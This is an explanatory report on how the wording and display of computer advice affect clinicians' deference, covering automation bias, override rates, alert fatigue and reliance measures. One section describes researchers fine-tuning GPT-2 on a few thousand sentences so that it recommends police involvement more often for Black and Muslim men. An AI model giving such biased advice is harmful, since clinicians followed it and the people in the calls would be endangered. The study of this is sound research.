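# How the wording and display of computer advice affect clinicians' deference and errors

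## What does it mean for a clinician to defer to a computer's advice?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient. One of its most common forms is the alert that appears while a doctor orders a drug. Doctors now also ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, questions and read the answers in ordinary prose. All of this software sometimes gives wrong advice, and the clinician usually still makes the decision. The patient's outcome therefore depends partly on the software's accuracy and partly on how the clinician responds to the advice. That response can change with the advice's wording and its position on the screen.

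Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated hospital prescribing system and asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to use it. Each student read a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe. Alerts opened in a box after the student entered a medicine, with a general warning about the type of error followed by the details. The student could remove the medicine, or override the alert, give a reason and prescribe it anyway. The box also linked to the standard Australian drug reference, where the student could check the warning. The experimenters had told every student that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double check.

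In some scenarios the alert was correct, and in others the experimenters planted a false alarm about a safe medicine. Students left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alarm, compared with 7.4% when the system gave no alerts. When the alert was correct, they overrode it only 8.3% of the time. However, this was a simulation, and every correct alert concerned a serious, unambiguous error. Doctors on real wards, who see many unimportant alerts, override a much larger share of alerts.

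### Kinds of advice and ways of showing it

Prescribing alerts differ in how much they obstruct the clinician. An interruptive alert stops her work until she answers or dismisses it. A noninterruptive alert appears on the screen but doesn't require a response. A hard stop blocks the order, either entirely or until a third party, such as a pharmacist, approves it. An override is a decision to proceed against an alert, and the override rate is the share of alerts that clinicians override.

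Other forms of decision support include electrocardiogram machines, which print a suggested reading of the heart's tracing, and computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. Diagnostic programs take a list of findings and return possible diseases, and predictive systems estimate the chance of an event such as a patient's sudden decline. A language model can do a little of all this in a few paragraphs. Its answers are harder to score than an alert because they can be partly correct, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. For example, a doctor might rightly accept the suggested diagnosis but also accept a wrong dose in the next sentence.

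The same advice can also take several forms. Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin, and the software correctly identifies an increased risk of bleeding. A descriptive message states the finding or risk, such as "raises bleeding risk with warfarin", and leaves the doctor to decide what to do. A directive message names the action, such as "choose another antibiotic". Either message can interrupt the doctor or appear in a side panel. It can include reasons, such as the mechanism of the interaction, a citation, or a figure for the system's confidence. The software can also require the doctor to give reasons before overriding the advice, as the students' system did.

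The timing of advice also varies. A warning might appear while the clinician is still choosing a drug, or after she has entered the order. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes concurrent advice, which arrives with the case, from sequential advice, which arrives only after the person has made a first decision alone.

Adding a citation gives the clinician something to check. A larger typeface only makes the advice more prominent, but that seems to matter too. Goddard's doctoral thesis at City University London, which reviewed 74 studies of automated advice, cites a 2003 experiment by Berner and colleagues in which users were more likely to follow incorrect advice when the display made it prominent.

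### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Researchers call it over-reliance when a clinician follows wrong advice and under-reliance when a clinician ignores correct advice. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the older terms for these errors, "misuse" and "disuse", to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. A design that simply makes advice more persuasive will tend to reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so a study that counts only one of these errors can make almost any design look good.

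In this report, reliance means how a clinician acts on a computer's advice, while trust is her attitude towards the system. A doctor may have a low opinion of a system and still follow it because she has patients waiting. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what she will do with a wrong suggestion.

The literature on automation distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission, which only partly match the two errors above. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it. This is also a kind of over-reliance, since the user takes the lack of an alert to mean that there is no problem. Lyell and colleagues measured omission errors in the scenarios with the false alarm, where the software also failed to flag a second medicine that was dangerous for the patient. Students missed this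 medicine in 49.1% of scenarios when they worked without any alerts, and in 77.8% when the software failed to flag it. The history and drug reference were the same in both conditions, so students using the software had presumably stopped looking.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, and so to adopt the system's errors. Researchers first described it in aviation. In medicine, much of the early evidence came from electrocardiograms, where a doctor can compare the computer's reading with the raw tracing beside it. Goddard pooled four controlled studies, three on electrocardiograms and one on nurses checking drug orders. Participants who saw the erroneous computer output erred in 231 of 427 decisions, compared with 172 of 407 for those who did not see it, a pooled risk ratio of 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to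 1.44). The bad advice did mislead people, though many of the errors would have happened without it.

*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the mistake led to patients receiving unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm or prevent clots.

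Much larger effects appear when experimenters first build up the system's credibility. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Because the experiment used a staged product with a high error rate, the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often wrong advice misleads clinicians in practice.

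Trained people defer to a computer partly to save effort. Checking its advice takes time and seems unnecessary when the system is usually reliable, and people hand over some of the responsibility along with the task. Goddard cites work in which physicians accepted a system's advice more readily when they were less sure of their own diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat attention as central. They argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, the failure to monitor a machine while other tasks compete for attention.

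However, lack of checking does not fully explain why people follow wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues note earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which researchers call looking but not seeing.

The evidence on workload is mixed. The review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found automation bias even in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify, and linked it to the mental load of the decision. Yet in the prescribing experiment, neither an interruption nor a longer, more complicated patient history changed the students' rate of automation errors. This may be because looking up one drug took about the same effort in every condition, but the experiment did not test that.

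The evidence on remedies is also mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias, and the students showed it even though they had just been told to double-check. Goddard, however, found some evidence that training reduces errors of commission.

### Measuring whether reliance is appropriate

The pooled studies compared people who saw bad advice with people who did not. A more direct method is to record each person's answer before and after the advice. Goddard found four studies that did this, and in them users changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. In one of the four, by Westbrook and colleagues, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50% even though 7% of cases went from right to wrong. The right-to-wrong percentages are shares of all cases, including the many in which no such change was possible because the user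 was already wrong or the advice was right.

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios that avoid this. In its method, a person gives a first answer, receives advice, then gives a final answer. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The paper sets aside the four in which the advice agrees with the first answer, because they don't show whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment. In the remaining four, the advice and the first answer disagree. If the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the person either switches (correct AI reliance) or does not (under-reliance). If the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the person either keeps the first answer (correct self-reliance) or gives it up (over-reliance).

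Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) turn these outcomes into rates over *N* cases:

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CAIR}_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CA}_i}\qquad\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CSR}_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{IA}_i}$$

CA is 1 when the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, and CAIR is 1 if the final answer in such a case was right. IA is 1 when the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, and CSR is 1 if the final answer in such a case was still right. All four are 0 otherwise. When the advice was right, RAIR is the share of her wrong first answers that she corrected by taking it. When the advice was wrong, RSR is the share of her right first answers that she kept. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) have since applied both ratios to physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

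Take a clinician who gets 70 of 100 cases right alone. The advice is right in 20 of the 30 she missed, and wrong in 10 of the 70 she had right. Assume that she only ever changes to the advised answer, and never changes when the advice agrees with her. Her final score is then

$$70 + 20\times\text{RAIR} - 10\times(1-\text{RSR})$$

Suppose the same clinician sees the same advice in two designs. With design A, her RAIR is 0.8 and her RSR is 0.4. With design B, her RAIR is 0.5 and her RSR is 1.0. For comparison, the table also includes a clinician who never takes advice and one who always does. Overrides are counted on the assumption that she and the system give the same wrong answer in the 10 cases where both are wrong.

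| | Never follows | Design A | Design B | Always follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| RSR | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers corrected (of 20) | 0 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Right answers abandoned (of 10) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Final answers correct (of 100) | 70 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Overrides (of 100) | 30 | 8 | 20 | 0 |

Clinicians reach 80 correct answers under both designs, the same number they would reach by always following the software's advice. A trial that reported only accuracy would therefore show no difference among the three, even though six patients under design A, and none under design B, get a wrong answer that they would not have gotten without the software.

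The override rate misleads in another way. It is 8% under A and 20% under B, so a hospital that wanted fewer overrides would choose A. Auditing the overrides would not help much either, because half are justified in each design (4 of 8 under A and 10 of 20 under B). Schoeffer and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no decisions, the same override rate can lead to very different accuracy. If a system is right in seven cases of ten and the user overrides it three times, she may get 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the cases right, depending on which three she overrides.

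Both designs leave 20 patients with a wrong answer, and one can argue that design B is no better because a missed correction hurts a patient as much as an abandoned right answer. But Chanda and colleagues call the abandoned right answer the more dangerous error, and Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a mistake the system led someone to make and one the person would have made alone.

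This also matters in practice because design A's results depend more on the quality of the advice than design B's do. If the system deteriorates and is wrong in 20 of the cases she had right, and her habits don't change, design A yields 74 correct answers and design B still yields 80. If instead the system improves and is right in 25 of the cases she missed, A yields 84 and B between 82 and 83. Which design suits a hospital depends on how well it knows its software and on how each kind of mistake affects patients.

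Appropriate scepticism means rejecting wrong advice while still accepting right advice, which requires both a high RSR and a high RAIR. The clinician who never follows advice has a perfect RSR, but she is not a good model because she rejects advice that would have corrected 20 of her errors. With both ratios at 1, the clinician in the example would be right in 90 cases. Schemmer and colleagues regard that as a theoretical goal, because some errors follow no pattern that a person could detect. They consider reliance appropriate when the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the system alone. The system in the example is right in 80 cases alone, so neither design meets this standard.

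The same paper includes a small demonstration of what the ratios can detect. Online participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, using advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. For some participants, the system also highlighted the words its advice was based on. RAIR was 38.9% with highlights and 29.6% without, while RSR was about 70% in both groups. Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

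Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks statistical grounding. They want to separate how often a person follows advice from how well she can tell good advice from bad, and they compare her with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. The objection is a strong one in medicine. If nothing in the chart or on the scan shows that a particular suggestion is wrong, it is sensible for a clinician to follow a system that is usually better than she is, and the resulting low RSR is hardly her fault. The ratios still describe what happened to the answers about patients, but they do not by themselves show that the clinician could have done better.

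Only 10 of the 100 cases in the example count towards RSR, so a study needs many cases, or many planted errors, to estimate it precisely. Asking for a first answer may also change the second, since people anchor on what they have already said. Most evidence on these measures comes from laypeople. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used novices. The measures also differed from study to study.

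Prescribing alerts are closer to the sequential method than most decision support is, because the doctor has usually entered her order before the alert appears. Her first decision is then on record, and the alert always conflicts with it. Here, RAIR is the share of right alerts that she accepts, and RSR is the share of false alarms that she overrides. The students in the prescribing experiment had a RAIR of about 0.92 and an RSR of about 0.36. These figures are rough because the students worked from a list someone else had written and may have left out some medicines before any alert appeared. The experimenters could calculate the figures only because they had decided in advance which alerts were false. A hospital's log records the order, the alert and the override, but someone has to review the charts to find out whether the alert was right.

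## How often do clinicians override alerts, and how often are they right?

Clinicians override most prescribing alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 observational studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Two later meta-analyses covered only alerts about interactions between drugs. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%), while O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, found a rate of 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%). Neither average is a good guide to the rate at a particular hospital, since individual rates in the 2025 review ranged from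 55.4% to 95.7%.

Some of the highest override rates come from allergy alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 of these alerts at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those about potentially life-threatening reactions such as anaphylaxis. Many of these overrides seem reasonable, because only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record. The rest concerned a related drug. In 70% of cases, the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts without harm.

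However, the prescribers don't seem to have been responding to the patient's history, since they overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of the patient receiving it. Physicians also told the researchers that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason to get past them. Many of the overrides were probably right, but the prescribers may not have checked.

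*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians were more selective in this study. They overrode 37% of alerts overall, but 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and about 4% when the patient had not.

Clinicians also override alerts because of when they appear. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, sent observers to three cardiac wards in a London hospital. The abstract gives an override rate of 69% for 199 alerts, but the text and table give 77 of 119 (65%). Prescribers overrode 80% of alerts during ward rounds and 51% at other times.

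Most of that difference came from a reminder to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Prescribers overrode it 14 of 15 times on ward rounds and 6 of 19 times elsewhere. In interviews, they said that junior doctors enter prescriptions while the round moves on and do the clot assessments in the afternoon. Doctors who overrode the reminder on a round may therefore have been postponing the assessment rather than rejecting it. The reminder also reappeared with every new medicine. One doctor recalled forgetting to press the override button, which left a patient without a prescription for potassium. Bell and colleagues did not judge whether any of the overrides were appropriate.

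### Which overrides are appropriate, and who decides

Researchers usually judge overrides by writing criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and a panel's advice, and applying them to the patient's chart. For example, a clinician can reasonably override a warning about two similar drugs if the patient is switching from one to the other. The table gives the ranges that Poly and colleagues collected, based on their study-by-study figures, which differ slightly from their summary for some types of alert.

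| Type of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides that reviewers found appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 91% | 83% to 100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% to 96% | 82% to 98% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Drug interaction | 56% to 96% | 0% to 84% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 12% to 88% |
| Drugs risky in old age | 2% to 87% | 14% to 57% |

Clinicians are usually right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. They override drug-interaction and kidney-function alerts about as often, but are much less consistently right to do so. This suggests that a hospital could remove many allergy and duplicate-drug alerts with little risk, but should review the others more carefully before removing them.

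The reviewers are mostly pharmacists and physicians, and they tend to agree. Researchers measure this agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97. But a high kappa only means that two people applied the same criteria in the same way. Other criteria could give a very different answer about how often overrides are right.

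In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians overrode 60.2% of 24,849 alerts. A physician and a pharmacist screened 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, judging them mainly by how dangerous each pair of drugs was. They considered 338 (68.2%) appropriate. A pharmacist then checked the patients' charts for those 338 overrides to see whether the clinician had taken the action that justified the override, such as ordering a blood test. Clinicians had done so in 214 cases, but in only 43 of the 121 where they had promised to monitor the patient. If an appropriate override has to include the follow-up, 43% of the 496 were appropriate.

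*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) shares several authors with that study and covers outpatient alerts from the same three years. Its override rate for interaction alerts was also 60.2%, but Poly and colleagues list only 12% of those overrides as appropriate. The two teams presumably sampled differently or used different criteria for appropriateness, though reviewers within each team agreed closely (kappa 0.84 and 0.89). The percentages in the table are therefore better for comparing types of alert within one study than for comparing hospitals.

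### Harm after overrides

The most detailed evidence on harm comes from a prospective study of six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of alerts. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. Reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' judgments then looked for injuries among patients who had received the drug the alert flagged.

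Poly and colleagues report that patients had 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness, they found that the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). Inappropriate overrides were also associated with 2.25 extra days in intensive care.

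The sixfold figure calls for some caution, partly because the reviewers considered only four of the 56 events definite. Many of the rest were a lengthening of the QT interval, a change on the electrocardiogram that raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but often causes no symptoms. The criteria for an appropriate override took account of the patient's QT interval beforehand, and a reading above 500 milliseconds afterwards counted as an adverse event. Patients whose interval was already long were therefore more likely both to fall into the inappropriate group and to have an event, regardless of the new drug's effect. Appropriate overrides can also carry risk. They were much more common, and by the published rates they preceded roughly 40 of the 56 events.

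Other studies had similar results but found few injuries. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) followed intensive care patients after warnings about high doses. Clinicians overrode 93% of these warnings, and reviewers found 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. Poly and colleagues report 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides of dose alerts and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) looked back at more than 47,000 overrides in intensive care and identified seven adverse events, which were more likely after inappropriate overrides. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse events after 43 overrides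 of alerts about drugs that doctors should not combine.

Outside intensive care, there is little evidence on clinical outcomes. Only five of the 44 studies in the review by O'Sullivan and colleagues examined them. For allergy alerts, *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study of outcomes, in which overrides rarely led to harm.

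Together, these studies make it fairly clear that inappropriate overrides are riskier than appropriate ones. They do not show how much harm a hospital would prevent by getting clinicians to override less, because they followed only the overrides. The harm prevented would also depend on what happens to patients when a clinician accepts a false alarm and withholds a drug they need.

### Two clinicians with the same override rate

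Suppose a hospital's software shows 1,000 alerts, of which 50 warn of a real danger and the rest are false alarms. Two clinicians each see all of them and override 900. The first heeds all 50 real warnings and 50 false alarms. The second heeds 100 alerts at random, of which five on average are real warnings, so she misses about 45.

| | First clinician | Second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
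| Real dangers heeded (of 50) | 50 | 5 |
| Real dangers missed | 0 | 45 |
| False alarms heeded (of 950) | 50 | 95 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 100% | 95% |

The two clinicians have the same override rate, though one catches every danger and the other catches a tenth of them. Reviewing their overrides would not distinguish them very well either. The second clinician does not read the alerts, yet 855 of her 900 overrides are right because 95% of the alerts are false. A high share of appropriate overrides, like the 83% to 100% for allergy alerts, may therefore reflect poor alerts more than good judgment.

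Suppose the hospital redesigns its alerts and both clinicians override 800 instead of 900. The first was already heeding every real danger, so the 100 extra alerts she accepts are all false alarms. The second, if she still chooses at random, now catches about 10 dangers and misses 40. A hospital that judged the redesign by override rate would consider it an improvement for both clinicians.

Override rates can be misleading. In two studies of kidney alerts, the clinicians with the lower override rate seem to have made more serious mistakes. Shah, Amato and Garlo (2021), in *Renal medication-related clinical decision support (CDS) alerts and overrides*, found that hospital clinicians overrode every alert over a year, but nearly all the alerts were inappropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, clinicians overrode 78.2% of alerts,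 but reviewers found only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate.

The first clinician has a RAIR (here, the share of real dangers heeded) of 100% and an RSR (the share of false alarms overridden) of 95%. The second has a RAIR of 10% and an RSR of 90%. A fair comparison of designs needs both ratios, so reviewers have to check accepted alerts as well as overrides. Most of the studies above reviewed only overrides, so they cannot show how often clinicians follow false alarms.

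### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for the second clinician's behaviour is alert fatigue, the decline in clinicians' response to alerts as they see more of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways this could happen. In overload, a clinician has too much information, much of it useless, to pick out what matters. In desensitisation, she responds less and less to a particular alert because she has seen it so often. A hospital would treat overload by removing useless alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

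The researchers tested both ideas on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. For each clinician, the researchers measured workload (patients and visits per year), the complexity of the work (alerts per visit and how many conditions the patients had), and the share of alerts that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. They used these repeats as a proxy for useless alerts because there were too many alerts to check by hand.

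The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference to how often she accepted reminders. But acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of her drug alerts. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so a further decline would have been hard to detect.

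These results support overload, but overriding may also cause some of the repeats. Once a clinician has given a vaccine, the software doesn't need to repeat the reminder, whereas a reminder she overrides can come back at the next visit. Clinicians who override more would then see more repeats, even if repetition had no effect on them. The study does show that clinicians tend to stick to their first response. They overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. Sticking to an earlier decision may be sensible if nothing about the patient has changed.

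Ancker and colleagues found no sign that clinicians became desensitised to alerts, but they could follow only six new reminders over time. Only one of these, a flu vaccine reminder, fell in acceptance after an early peak, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. They also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

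Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analysed a far larger dataset of 2.7 million noninterruptive alerts to 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital over 18 months. The doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts. The override rate began to rise after about a year and was on average 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. It rose more among doctors who received more alerts. This is consistent with desensitisation, although the researchers did not check whether the later alerts were as useful as the earlier ones. The evidence that many alerts per visit lead to more overrides is stronger than the evidence that a given alert loses its effect over time, and neither study shows how many of the extra overrides were mistakes.

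In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate, and only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way. They propose defining alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes, though nobody has yet tested this measure.

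They also argue that fatigue is a likelier explanation when clinicians override all types of alert at similar rates. By that reasoning, fatigue alone does not explain the overrides by intensive care clinicians in Boston, who overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts but only 2.3% of alerts about drugs that are risky in old age. It is a likelier explanation for the Alabama prescribers, who overrode nearly every allergy alert whatever the drug or the reaction.

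## Does directive wording make clinicians follow advice, even when it is wrong?

A hospital whose clinicians override most alerts can try rewriting the alerts as instructions. This takes little work, but firmer wording may make clinicians follow both right and wrong advice more often. Few experiments with clinicians have compared directive and non-directive wording, and the most direct comparison concerned emergency calls rather than prescriptions.

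### The crisis-line experiment

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Both mistakes are serious, because a violent patient can injure medical responders and a police visit can endanger a nonviolent one.

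The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African American, and whether it described him as Muslim or did not mention religion. In one version, he had not taken drugs or alcohol because he was a practising Muslim. Since the emergency stayed the same, a consistent difference in how often participants called the police for Black and white men would show that race had affected their decisions.

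One group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts decided without advice. The other participants received advice from GPT-2, an early language model, which the researchers had trained further to produce two versions. Training on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to make the biased version much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African American or Muslim. The unbiased version suggested calling the police equally often whatever the man's race or religion.

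Each clinician saw advice from only one version of the model, in one of two wordings, which made four groups of 79 to 90 clinicians each. The directive wording ("prescriptive" in the paper) was of the form "our model thinks you should call for police help". The descriptive wording was "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

The results are odds ratios, so 1 means that two kinds of call were equally likely to lead to police involvement, and 2 means that the odds were twice as high for one kind. Clinicians without advice showed no sign of bias against Black men (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.17) or Muslim men (0.85, 0.60 to 1.20). With directive advice from the biased model, the ratios rose to 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) for Black men and 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) for Muslim men. With descriptive flags from the same model, they were 1.12 for Black men and 0.79 for Muslim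 men, and neither was clearly different from 1. The non-experts' results were similar, so clinical experience gave little protection against the biased advice.

Adam and colleagues also measured how strongly the advice influenced people by comparing the odds of calling the police when the model favoured the police with the odds when it favoured medical help. With directive wording, the clinicians' odds ratio was 2.74 for the unbiased model and 2.82 for the biased one, so they followed both about equally. With descriptive wording, the ratio was 1.57 for the unbiased model and 0.87 for the biased one.

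The paper concludes that descriptive flags let clinicians correct a model's mistakes. But the flags also seem to have reduced the influence of the unbiased model, whose advice clinicians had less reason to resist.

The researchers showed that advice shifted decisions towards involving the police for some men and not others. They had no correct answers for the eight calls, so they could not measure how often a clinician gave up a right answer for a wrong one. This also means we cannot calculate RAIR (how often people accept a right correction) or RSR (how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice). They also note that stating a man's race in plain text may not provoke the prejudice that a name, an accent or a photograph would, so the clinicians who received no advice may have been less fair than they appeared.

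### Testing the difference between the wordings

The paper analysed each group separately and found significant bias with directive wording but not with descriptive wording. This does not establish a difference between the two groups, because two nearly equal estimates can fall on opposite sides of the usual threshold for significance.

The published confidence intervals are enough to make the comparison directly. The method is to take the logarithm of each odds ratio, work out its standard error from the width of its interval, and divide the difference between the two logarithms by their combined standard error:

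$$z=\frac{\ln \text{OR}_1-\ln \text{OR}_2}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}}\qquad\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{\ln(\text{upper limit})-\ln(\text{lower limit})}{3.92}$$

A *z* above 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold. The table gives the results for clinicians, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison of the odds of calling the police | Directive wording | Descriptive wording | Directive divided by descriptive | *z* |
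|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model favours police rather than medical help | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) | 3.24 (1.75 to 5.99) | 3.8 |
| Unbiased model favours police rather than medical help | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) | 1.75 (0.95 to 3.20) | 1.8 |
| Muslim man rather than religion not mentioned (biased model) | 1.49 (1.01 to 2.21) | 0.79 (0.53 to 1.18) | 1.89 (1.08 to 3.30) | 2.2 |
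| African American man rather than white man (biased model) | 1.54 (1.06 to 2.25) | 1.12 (0.76 to 1.65) | 1.38 (0.80 to 2.36) | 1.2 |

Clinicians clearly followed the biased model more when its advice was directive. There is moderate evidence that directive wording also increased bias against Muslim men. For Black men, the difference between the wordings among clinicians could easily be due to chance, but non-experts showed a similar difference, and combining the two groups gives a ratio of 1.46 (1.03 to 2.07). Descriptive wording may therefore reduce racial bias too, but the clinicians' results alone do not establish this.

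The same method supports the paper's other main finding, that biased directive advice can make fair decisions unfair. Clinicians who received such advice were more biased against both Black men (*z* about 2.4) and Muslim men (*z* about 2.1) than clinicians who received no advice.

### The missing message

The two wordings also differed in how often clinicians saw a message. With directive wording, they saw a recommendation for either the police or medical help on every call. With descriptive wording, they saw a flag when the model favoured the police and nothing when it favoured medical help. The directive odds ratio therefore reflects the influence of two opposing messages, while the descriptive one may reflect only that of the flag.

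The missing sentence about medical help could account for almost all of the drop in the clinicians' odds ratio with the unbiased model, from 2.74 with directive sentences to 1.57 with flags. If the two directive sentences are equally persuasive and showing nothing has no influence, each sentence contributes a factor of about 1.66 to the 2.74. Removing the sentence about medical help would then leave an odds ratio of 1.66, close to the observed 1.57, even if the choice of words made no difference.

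This explanation is less convincing for the biased model, because the same assumption gives an odds ratio of 1.68, well above the observed 0.87. Something else must have made clinicians disregard those flags, and the wording is a plausible cause. A cleaner experiment would also have shown a descriptive message, such as "our model found a low risk of violence", for the other calls.

### Whether softer wording makes clinicians more discerning

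Softer wording is most useful if it reduces the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice. The table offers only weak evidence that it does. Directive wording multiplied the biased model's influence by 3.24 and the unbiased model's by 1.75, but the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance (*z* about 1.4).

Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians might have treated the two sets of flags differently because the biased model favoured calling the police more often overall, and clinicians may have thought it unreasonable to call them so often. That scepticism would be appropriate, but it would depend on the model making a conspicuous number of alarming suggestions, and clinicians might not notice a subtler bias.

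Softer wording is less attractive if it weakens right and wrong advice equally. The clinician in the earlier example gets 70 of 100 cases right alone, and her software is right in 20 of the cases she misses and wrong in 10 of those she gets right. If she accepts 80% of the right corrections and 60% of the wrong ones when the advice is directive, she gains 16 correct answers and loses six, ending with 80. If descriptive wording halves both percentages, she gains eight and loses three, ending with 75.

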